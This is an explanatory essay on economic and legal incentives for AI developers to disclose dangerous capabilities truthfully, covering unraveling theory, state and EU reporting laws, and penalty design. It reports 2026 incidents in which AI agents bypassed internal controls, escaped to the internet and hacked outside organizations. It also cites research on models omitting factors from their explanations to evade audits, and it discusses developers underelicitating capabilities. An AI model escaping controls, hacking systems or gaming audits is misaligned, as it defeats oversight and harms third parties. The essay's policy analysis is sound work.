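# Incentives for AI Developers to Disclose Dangerous Capabilities Truthfully

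## Why a developer might hide a dangerous capability, and when silence gives it away

*Developers*, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, test them for *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unaided. Developers run most of the tests themselves, often on models that nobody outside the company can use yet, so they tend to learn of a dangerous capability before any government, customer or rival does. Disclosing it can lose them a good deal of money. Researchers who work on disclosure incentives study what would make telling the truth the better choice anyway. Much of this research is older than modern AI. Around 1980, economists worked out when a seller who knows something bad about a product will admit it, and their reasoning also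 applies, with some serious gaps, to a developer with an alarming test result.

### What a test shows, and four ways to hide it

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that stands in for the harm. To test for hacking, testers might put the model in a sealed-off copy of a company network and count the machines it breaks into. For biology, they might ask it to find the mistakes in a laboratory protocol and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. The score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task when it gets one attempt and no tools, but complete it with software tools, a hundred attempts and no training to refuse. A developer has a *finding* when a result reasonably supports the conclusion that the model has a dangerous capability. Ordinary use can also produce a finding, such as when staff catch a customer using the model for a real break-in.

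At first, only the people who ran the test and their managers see the result. An outside testing firm or a government institute may see part of it, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The public sees what the developer chooses to publish or, where disclosure laws exist, what they require it to publish.

Suppose thorough testing shows that a model can break into seven of ten test networks. The developer can hide this in four ways. It can withhold the result. It can say, vaguely but truthfully, that the model has improved at security tasks. It can test weakly, giving the model one attempt and no tools, and publish an accurate score of one in ten, which is usually called *underelicitation*. Or it can decline to test for hacking at all.

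A developer that withholds a test result or reports it vaguely still has a record that an auditor or an unhappy employee could produce. If it tested weakly or never tested, there is no such record, and its staff can truthfully say they knew of no danger. Weak testing can also be unintentional, because strong testing takes time and skilled people, and a team short of both will miss some of what a model can do.

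### What a developer loses and gains by telling

The *disclosure cost* is what a developer loses, apart from any penalties, when others learn of a finding. The release may slip by months while engineers build safeguards. Customers may go elsewhere, a government may restrict the model, and if harm follows, the victims' lawyers will quote the developer's own report. Rivals also learn that the capability is within reach. Some of the damage can fall on the whole industry. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal what they know about their products, gives this as the reason no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful.

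But disclosing a dangerous capability can also improve a developer's reputation and earn it trust. A developer that has reported bad news before is easier to believe when it reports good news, and regulators, large customers and its own staff may all value that credibility. Disclosure can also bring practical help. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which developers send safety information to government bodies, to one another and to independent experts. Government specialists who receive a report of, say, a new biological capability could propose further tests or safeguards. Developers receive information from one another only if they contribute some themselves. They share commercially sensitive details of how they train their models only with government, which reduces the commercial risk of joining.

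Reciprocity probably works best on developers that have something to learn from the others, since a company well ahead of its rivals gets little in return. Because the rule rewards any contribution, a developer could also share its minor findings, collect everyone else's, and withhold its worst result.

### The unraveling argument

Silence may not help the developer much, because outsiders can draw conclusions from it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, went further and concluded that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by withholding information. Economists call this argument *unraveling*. Milgrom meant it to cover firms facing a regulator as well as salesmen facing a buyer.

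Four imaginary developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, have each tested their own model. Fairly interpreted, the results imply a 10% probability of a dangerous capability for Alder, 20% for Birch, 30% for Cedar and 40% for Elm. Customers know the four probabilities but not which developer has which, and they pay a developer less the higher they believe its risk to be. Publishing is free, anyone can check a published result, and nobody can publish a false one. If all four keep quiet, customers assume the average, 25%, for each of them. That overstates Alder's risk, so Alder publishes its result, and the average for the other three rises to 30%.

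| Developers still silent | Risk customers assume for each | Who gains most by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm | 25% | Alder (10%) |
| Birch, Cedar, Elm | 30% | Birch (20%) |
| Cedar, Elm | 35% | Cedar (30%) |
| Elm | 40% | Nobody: customers already assume the true figure |

The steps don't have to happen one after another. Customers who can follow the reasoning start from the bottom row and treat any silent developer as an Elm.

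Vague wording doesn't help a seller either, because buyers assume the worst value consistent with what the seller says. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, the buyer assumes it is empty.

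Milgrom's proof covers any amount of evidence and any degree of vagueness, so long as reports are never false. Write θ for quality (here, the safety of the model), x for the evidence the seller holds, and r(x) for the report the seller makes on it. The seller could always have shown everything, so the chosen report must leave at least as good an impression as the full evidence would:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

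Buyers who interpret reports correctly are right on average. Both sides of the inequality therefore equal E[θ], the quality buyers expected before anyone spoke, when averaged over all the evidence that might have turned up. Since one side never exceeds the other, the two must be equal whatever the evidence. In other words, buyers can overrate one seller only by underrating another, and the underrated seller would speak up.

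### Where the argument fails

If all this held for AI, a disclosure law would be unnecessary. Dranove and Jin observe that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets, and they list eight assumptions behind the argument, several of them strong. For AI developers, the first problem is the assumption that everyone knows the developer has a result to disclose.

Milgrom acknowledged that the model assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Few buyers can do this. Accounting researchers found the same problem with company managers. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has a bad forecast or none at all. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory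 Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply this to dangerous products. Consumers think only somewhat worse of a silent firm, because it may never have investigated the risks.

Suppose 100 developers have one model each, and one model in five is dangerous. Half of the developers run accurate tests and publish only good results. Of these 50, 40 find that their models are safe and say so, while ten find a dangerous capability and keep quiet. The other 50 have no results to publish, and ten of their models are also dangerous. So 20 of the 60 silent developers have dangerous models. If outsiders can't tell which silent developers tested, even perfect reasoning will only raise their estimate of the risk from 20% to 33% for each silent developer, including the ten that know their models are dangerous.

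In general, if a share t of developers test and a share d of models are dangerous, the believed risk after silence is

d / (d + (1 − t)(1 − d)).

With d at 20%, the figure is 71% when nine in ten developers test, and it reaches 100% only when all of them do. Silence is therefore strong evidence of danger when every developer tests, or when outsiders can find out who has tested. A developer that admits to running a test and then publishes nothing is in the same position as Elm. The formula also assumes that the decision to test is unrelated to the danger. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this assumption fails if firms have some idea of their own risk, and that consumers would then take the absence of testing as a bad sign in itself.

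Outsiders can sometimes tell afterwards that a developer withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who hear bad news from another source. A manager who had kept quiet may then release a figure because it is less bad than what investors now fear, and the timing reveals that the manager had withheld it. Similarly, if a developer releases a mildly worrying test result the week after outsiders demonstrate something worse, it has probably had that result for a while.

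Readers also have limited time. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's evidence. The seller shows the most favorable pieces, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no more favorable than the worst one shown. A developer with several hundred test results and an audience that reads only the summary is in much the same position as the seller.

Cost is another weak point. Suppose that publishing costs each of the four developers as much as six extra percentage points of believed risk would. Alder and Birch still publish. Cedar stays silent, because outsiders then assume its risk is 35%, while publishing its true 30% would be as bad for it as a believed risk of 36%. Elm can stay silent too and also be assumed to be at 35%. Dranove and Jin report the same general pattern from the theory, in which only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose when disclosure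 has a cost. According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a higher cost raises the threshold, while more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information does the firm more harm. The second result gives developers one more reason to test weakly, since outsiders will not read much into a developer's silence if they think its tests are crude.

In these models, disclosure costs the same flat fee whether the news is good or bad, but a developer has more to lose from disclosing bad news. A clean result costs almost nothing to publish and may win customers, while finding a dangerous capability can delay a release for months. A regulator usually needs evidence before it restricts a product, and a court needs evidence before it awards damages. A developer that stays silent and is only suspected of hiding a capability is therefore much better off than one that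 confesses, even though outsiders could in principle treat both just as harshly.

The unraveling argument also depends on the audience noticing the silence and working out what it means. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have not usually shown diners their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to, and that diners went on eating there. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the inference in the laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player, the receiver, or stay silent. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. By the unraveling argument, every sender with a 2 or higher should show it, and a receiver who sees no number should guess 1. A receiver who reads nothing into silence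 would guess 3, the middle of the range.

In the laboratory, senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld varied with what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average, so the withholding seems calculated. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed numbers, at least when they had no repeated feedback. A regulator's staff should do better than laboratory subjects playing for small sums, but they would also lack that feedback. Hidden findings about AI come to light rarely and late, so nobody gets many chances to learn what a silent developer was withholding.

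Unraveling also requires results that others can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A statement that testers found no dangerous capability is closer to the doctor's claim. To check it, an outsider would need access to the model, the tasks and the grading, and would still have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. Full publication is sometimes unwise, since a detailed biological test could help a malicious reader cause harm. When quality is hard to verify, Grossman proposes a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Warranties are less well suited to dangerous AI capabilities, because a developer could hardly compensate for the losses from a biological attack, and most of the victims would not be its customers.

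The argument that silence gives away a dangerous capability does not apply when a developer tests weakly. Grossman's seller discloses the truth "when he knows it", but a developer that has deliberately avoided finding out can publish all its results without revealing the capability.

### What a mechanism adds

Silence does not reliably give a developer away, so truthful disclosure requires a change in incentives. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that attaches payments, penalties or permissions to what people report. It is *incentive-compatible* if telling the truth is each party's best choice under those rules. Suppose reporting a finding would cost a developer $100 million in delays and lost sales, while hiding it carries an expected loss of $30 million. The developer hides it. To make honesty its best choice, the rules must close the $70 million gap by raising the expected loss from concealment,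 lowering the cost of reporting, or both. The rules must also keep honesty the best choice for developers with nothing to report, since large payments for every finding would tempt some of them to invent one.

There are endless possible schemes, but a theorem from the 1970s, the *revelation principle*, makes the search manageable. For any mechanism in which everyone acts in their own interest, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism that asks people what they know and produces the same outcome. Suppose a regulator offers two licences. One allows a quick release but requires a large deposit, which the developer forfeits if a dangerous capability turns up within a year. The other is slow and requires extra safeguards but no deposit. Developers with clean results choose the quick licence, and developers that have found a dangerous capability choose the slow one. The regulator could instead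 ask each developer whether it has found one and assign the matching licence. A developer that hid a finding would get the quick licence and the deposit, which it would have turned down if given the choice, so it has no reason to lie. In the general proof, the designer likewise promises to choose for each party what that party would have chosen for itself.

A designer can therefore consider only schemes that make honesty the best choice, without missing a better scheme. The theorem does not make honesty easier to secure, since the truthful version keeps every burden and concession of the original. It also assumes that the regulator can bind itself. If developers suspect that an answer given in exchange for lenient treatment will later be used to prosecute them, they will choose their answers with that in mind. In its simple form, the theorem also takes what each party knows as given. A developer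 that has never tested can truthfully report that it has no finding, so the rules must also make testing worthwhile, especially because a duty to report bad results can itself discourage testing.

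## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and by when

Lawmakers can set three parts of a reporting duty separately: the *trigger* (the event or knowledge that starts the duty), the *recipient* and the *deadline*. A bad choice of one can make the other two less effective. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if it applies only after people have died. And if a law requires developers to report every worrying test result and makes all the reports public, developers have a reason to look for fewer such results.

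A duty to report can begin before or after harm occurs. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) draw on reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power and pesticides, and distinguish four stages. A *hazard* is a dangerous condition in the system itself. It becomes a *situation* when the system is exposed to the outside world. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a *harm event* is one that did. For the model that can break into seven of ten test networks, that ability is a hazard, and connecting the model to the internet creates a situation. If the model then leaves its test environment and staff stop it before it does harm, that is a near miss. Most findings are evidence of hazards, but most of the incident-reporting duties now imposed on AI developers apply only once harm has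 occurred.

### Duties that start with harm

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the third state to adopt the same template. All three laws cover "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, these developers must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

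- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

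A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. The more serious limit for disclosure is that only the item on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed.

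| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
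| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The laws in all three states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's law has been in force since January 2026. The other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold,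 a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The deadlines differ more in what triggers them than in their length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer can gain time by delaying its conclusion that one has occurred. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes that harder, because its 72 hours also start once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses reasonable belief alone. US chemicals law similarly requires companies to report information that "reasonably supports" a conclusion of substantial risk.

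The EU's trigger is broader. Article 55, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, whereas the catastrophic-risk definition in the American laws requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Latham & Watkins gives the fine ceiling shown in the table.

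A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help developers comply, defines "without undue delay" in days. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. These periods begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report can be incomplete, so a signatory can't withhold it because its investigation is unfinished. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

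### Duties that start with a test result

The state laws do impose a weaker duty to disclose test results. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In California the developer can choose the alternative schedule itself, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

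Suppose a developer finds on March 1 that its model breaks into seven of ten test networks, and releases the model on September 1. The developer has had no critical safety incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour limit applies. The public learns of the result in September from the developer's own summary. If the developer uses the model in-house and has assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, a state agency may receive a summary by about June. If the developer instead never releases or uses the model, it doesn't have to tell anyone.

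The published summary covers only the assessments a developer carries out under its own safety framework, and the developer sets the thresholds in that framework, so weak testing can satisfy the duty. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should cover a developer that reports one success in ten attempts when it knows of seven. But they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer that never ran the stronger test could probably rely on that exemption. The California Legislature found that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but the definition of an incident that it enacted requires harm or deception.

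Developers that sign the EU code write a report on each model for the AI Office and publish a summary when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They also keep detailed evaluation results for at least ten years after release and hand them over on request. An official who knows what to ask for can therefore get more information under the code than under the state laws.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that sees alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. Securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident only if it decides that the incident matters to investors, and then within four business days. State data-breach laws apply only when certain kinds of personal information are exposed.

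Several bills would change this. One that Merken and Scarcella describe would make AI companies report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three larger proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably see some results before the company decided what to report. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

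### What the 2026 incidents triggered

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had bypassed its internal controls and reached the open internet. The agents had then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation.

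OpenAI handled a second case less well. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish.

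Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic also reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that officials in California said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold. The statute's wording could support that conclusion. The items on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply because nobody died or was injured. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the acts that can create a catastrophic risk, but the losses were far below $1 billion. The remaining item covers deception, and an agent can get past a control without deceiving anyone if it finds a gap that nobody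 closed. Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the episode would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

The same reasoning applies to the Medicare and Gemini cases. Neither caused known harm on the required scale, and hacking an outside organization does not itself deceive the developer. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the laws that take effect in January 2027 would not have changed the result.

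Whether the EU duty applied to Hugging Face is still disputed. The intrusion caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, at least on a narrow reading. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding, and the code of practice commits only its signatories. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) discusses serious incidents at greater length, but it concerns a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and does not cover Article 55.

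Another dispute is whether the Act covers testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that the Act therefore does not apply when an agent escapes during the testing of an unreleased model. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create duties. The developer's argument is also weaker if the model was already on sale.

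The AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient and began to investigate. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Those cases may determine the scope of Article 55.

A month's delay like the one in the Medicare case would plainly exceed the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The limit would not have helped the public learn about Gemini, because reports go to the authorities. None of the four incident duties requires a developer whose model has hacked an organization to tell that organization. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table without telling the Australian government that it had been hacked.

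### Choosing the recipient

Published reports let customers, researchers and journalists compare developers and check whether officials are doing their job. California, New York and Illinois instead exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from their public records laws and give the public an anonymized annual overview, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and no later than 2029 in Illinois. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that such reports might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". With so few frontier developers, an overview detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it describes, so the agencies will be tempted to say very little.

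Keeping reports confidential can lower the cost of honesty. In the earlier example, reporting a finding cost a developer $100 million and hiding it carried an expected loss of $30 million. If $40 million of the $100 million comes from customers who leave when they hear the news, a confidential report costs only $60 million, and the gap that penalties have to close shrinks from $70 million to $30 million. But a developer can't earn a public reputation for candor from reports the public never sees, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency acted on them.

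Trade secrets are a weak reason to keep a whole report secret. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report describe the hazardous use without disclosing the model's architecture, training methods or data. Similarly, the state laws let developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the documents they must publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The risk of helping attackers is more serious, because a full account of a new hacking method also shows attackers how to use it. Wei and Heim observe that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning, but that sharing details of security vulnerabilities carries risks. A scheme could therefore publish the date, the developer and the kind of capability or incident, and share the method only with people who can defend against it.

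The choice of which government agency receives reports also affects candor. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems in other industries rarely succeed at both helping the industry learn from failures and punishing those responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Regulators may even avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on themselves. American aviation separates the two jobs. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system for the aviation regulator and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. Illinois instead has developers send each incident report to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue them for a fine under the act. This helps enforcement, but a developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies will probably consult its lawyers before reporting it.

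Two proposals go beyond current laws and would have developers report evidence of a dangerous capability before any harm occurs. The first, an information-sharing system designed by Kolt and colleagues, covers test results, near misses and signs that a model can, for example, write malicious software, copy itself or help with biological weapons. Reports to rivals and experts could leave out the developer's name to limit damage to its reputation, but government would see the name. Developers might pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues don't set a deadline. Reports could be due a set number of days before or after a release, or when a model crosses a capability threshold, though they admit a threshold may be harder to define.

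*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a clearinghouse for reports of AI capabilities with both harmful and protective uses. Whoever finds such a capability would report it to a government "coordinator", which would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. For instance, if a model turned out to be good at finding flaws in hospital software, the coordinator could alert the agency that helps hospitals with security, and that agency could start warning hospitals before the model's release. IAPS wants Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report such capabilities. It also asks developers to set up procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers.

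The clearinghouse is better for urgent and sensitive findings because it sends them to people who can act and to few others, but it makes everyone depend on one office's judgment of what is noteworthy. The wider circulation that Kolt and colleagues propose lets other developers check their own models for the same capability, but it also creates more chances for a leak.

### Near misses and internal use

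GovAI, a research organization, recommends widening the existing laws so that mandatory reporting covers near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants rules on the data that developers must preserve and a way to share lessons across the industry. It notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. Gemini and Claude did their hacking during tests, which supports the recommendation to include incidents during evaluation.

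An obvious objection to these reporting requirements is that they are burdensome. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may lack the resources to collect and document so much information, and that government may lack the capacity to analyze it. Vague definitions add to the work. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized the EU's definition of a serious incident, which contains several unclear or undefined terms.

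Besides creating paperwork, over-reporting could keep officials from reading the most important reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 tasks, an agent tries to access an off-limits computer. That is ten near misses a day, or 3,650 a year, from one company. If the law punishes a missing report but not a needless one, the developer will report every near miss. Officials with time to study 200 reports will read about one in 18. A developer with something to hide might even welcome this, since it could meet its legal duty by filing the one report that matters, and officials would probably not read it.

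A narrower trigger would avoid most of the flood of reports. A law could require a separate report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, and accept periodic totals for failed attempts. The Hugging Face, Medicare and Gemini cases would all have required separate reports. The EU code partly follows this approach. Signatories may combine similar serious incidents in one report, and they include aggregate data on near misses when it is relevant to an incident.

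Even that rule would not cover the model that breaks into seven of ten sealed test networks and never leaves them, because nothing has happened outside the laboratory. The government would learn of it only if evidence of capability triggered a report, as Kolt and colleagues and IAPS propose. A developer can avoid that trigger by testing too weakly to produce the evidence.

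## Setting the penalty for hiding a finding and the lower one for reporting it

A duty to report findings changes little if a developer loses less by breaking it than by obeying it. That comparison depends partly on three quantities. The *concealment penalty*, s, is what a developer pays if a finding it hid is discovered. The *self-report penalty*, r, is the smaller amount, possibly zero, that it pays if it reports the finding itself. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a hidden finding is discovered through an audit, an insider or an accident.

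### How a discount can leave deterrence unchanged

Modern work on penalties starts with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Offenders who may escape a fine give it less weight, so deterrence depends on the expected fine, which is the probability of detection, p, times the size of the fine, s. *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (1998), compares a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection to a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. Both produce an expected fine of $1,000, but the second needs far fewer inspections. Taken to its limit, the argument favors the largest fine an offender can pay and a low detection probability.

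Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of confessing. Someone who has broken a rule can report it and pay r for certain, or keep quiet and run a risk p of paying s. If only the average loss matters to them, they report when

r ≤ ps.

With a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, an offender will confess if the reduced fine for confessing, r, is at most $100. Setting r at exactly $100 leaves deterrence unchanged, because anyone thinking of breaking the rule expects to lose $100 either way, but the authority no longer has to inspect those who confess. Suppose it inspects one firm in ten, and 200 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule. The reduced fine cuts inspections from 100 to 80, because the 200 offenders confess and the authority inspects a tenth of the other 800.

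To persuade an offender to confess, the discount must be at least s(1 − p), where s is the full penalty and p is the chance of detection, so it has to be larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a suspect who confesses when the police have little evidence should get a large reduction, and one who confesses late a small one. A developer that faces a $600 million penalty for concealment and a 30% chance of detection would accept a penalty of up to $180 million for reporting. Once a journalist has started asking questions and the chance has risen to 90%, it would accept up to $540 million, so the regulator can withdraw most of the discount. Kaplow and Shavell observe that in practice the discount is often modest even when offenders have a good chance of escaping. Halving a fine persuades only offenders who think the chance of detection is at least 50%.

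Self-reporting also adds costs because officials have to process every report, whereas they would have caught only some of the offenders. If an inspection costs $2 million and p is 30%, self-reporting saves an average of $600,000 in inspections per offender, but officials must also handle the 70% of cases they would otherwise have missed. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, self-reporting saves money only if handling a case costs less than about $860,000.

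A discount for self-reporting also does not guarantee the same level of compliance once a regulator chooses a new inspection rate. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, modeled industries with few firms. Frontier AI is closer to such an industry than to a market of many small sellers. Self-reporting always improved overall welfare in their model. But if auditing a large firm costs about the same as auditing a small one, the best audit rate in a concentrated industry is lower with self-reporting than without it, and so is compliance. If larger firms cost more to audit, the result reverses. Compliance can fall partly because the regulator audits only firms that report no harm, so each firm it persuades to behave well is another firm to audit.

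In all these models, the reported act is an offense, and r is partly a punishment for it. But a developer that tests an AI model before release and finds that it can break into networks has usually done nothing wrong, so r can be zero. A positive r makes more sense if the developer has broken another rule, for example by releasing the model without the safeguards it had promised.

### Auditing different grades of report

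Some findings are worse than others, and a regulator may want to charge more for reporting the worst. Kaplow and Shavell worked out how often it must then audit each grade of report. Let r_j be the penalty for reporting grade j, r_max the highest of these penalties, and s_max the most that a developer can have to pay in total. The audit rate for grade j is

p_j = (r_max − r_j) / (s_max − r_j).

A developer with the worst kind of finding pays r_max if it reports honestly. If it reports grade j instead, it pays r_j now, and with probability p_j an audit exposes the lie and it pays a further s_max − r_j. Lying doesn't lower its expected penalty as long as r_j + p_j(s_max − r_j) is at least r_max, and the formula gives the lowest audit rate that meets this condition.

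Suppose a developer pays no penalty if it reports no finding, $100 million if it reports a moderate finding and $300 million if it reports a severe one, and the maximum penalty is $600 million.

| What the developer reports | Self-report penalty | Audit rate | Expected payment if the finding is really severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | $0 | 300/600 = 50% | 50% of $600 million = $300 million |
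| Moderate finding | $100 million | 200/500 = 40% | $100 million + 40% of $500 million = $300 million |
| Severe finding | $300 million | 0% | $300 million |

A developer with a severe finding expects to pay $300 million whatever it reports. Kaplow and Shavell assume that a developer in this position tells the truth, but a careful regulator would audit slightly more often to make sure. A developer with a moderate finding has a much stronger reason to be honest, because it pays $100 million if it reports the finding and can expect to pay $300 million if it denies it.

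Under this rule, developers that report nothing wrong face the most audits, and an audit that confirms a report costs the developer nothing extra. Companies could avoid scrutiny by hiding problems if a regulator instead concentrated on those that admit to them, as it might be inclined to do. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this danger with language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If a verifier checks mainly the reported factors, a model can escape scrutiny by leaving some out. In the paper's experiments, reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that did not depend on the report made honesty score better than complete omission in almost every case.

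The zero audit rate for severe findings means only that the regulator has no reason to doubt the confession. Officials would still want to examine the model to decide what safeguards it needs. The theory also assumes that each party has committed a single act, but a developer could have two severe findings and confess to one of them to avoid an audit. A regulator should therefore keep some audits at every grade.

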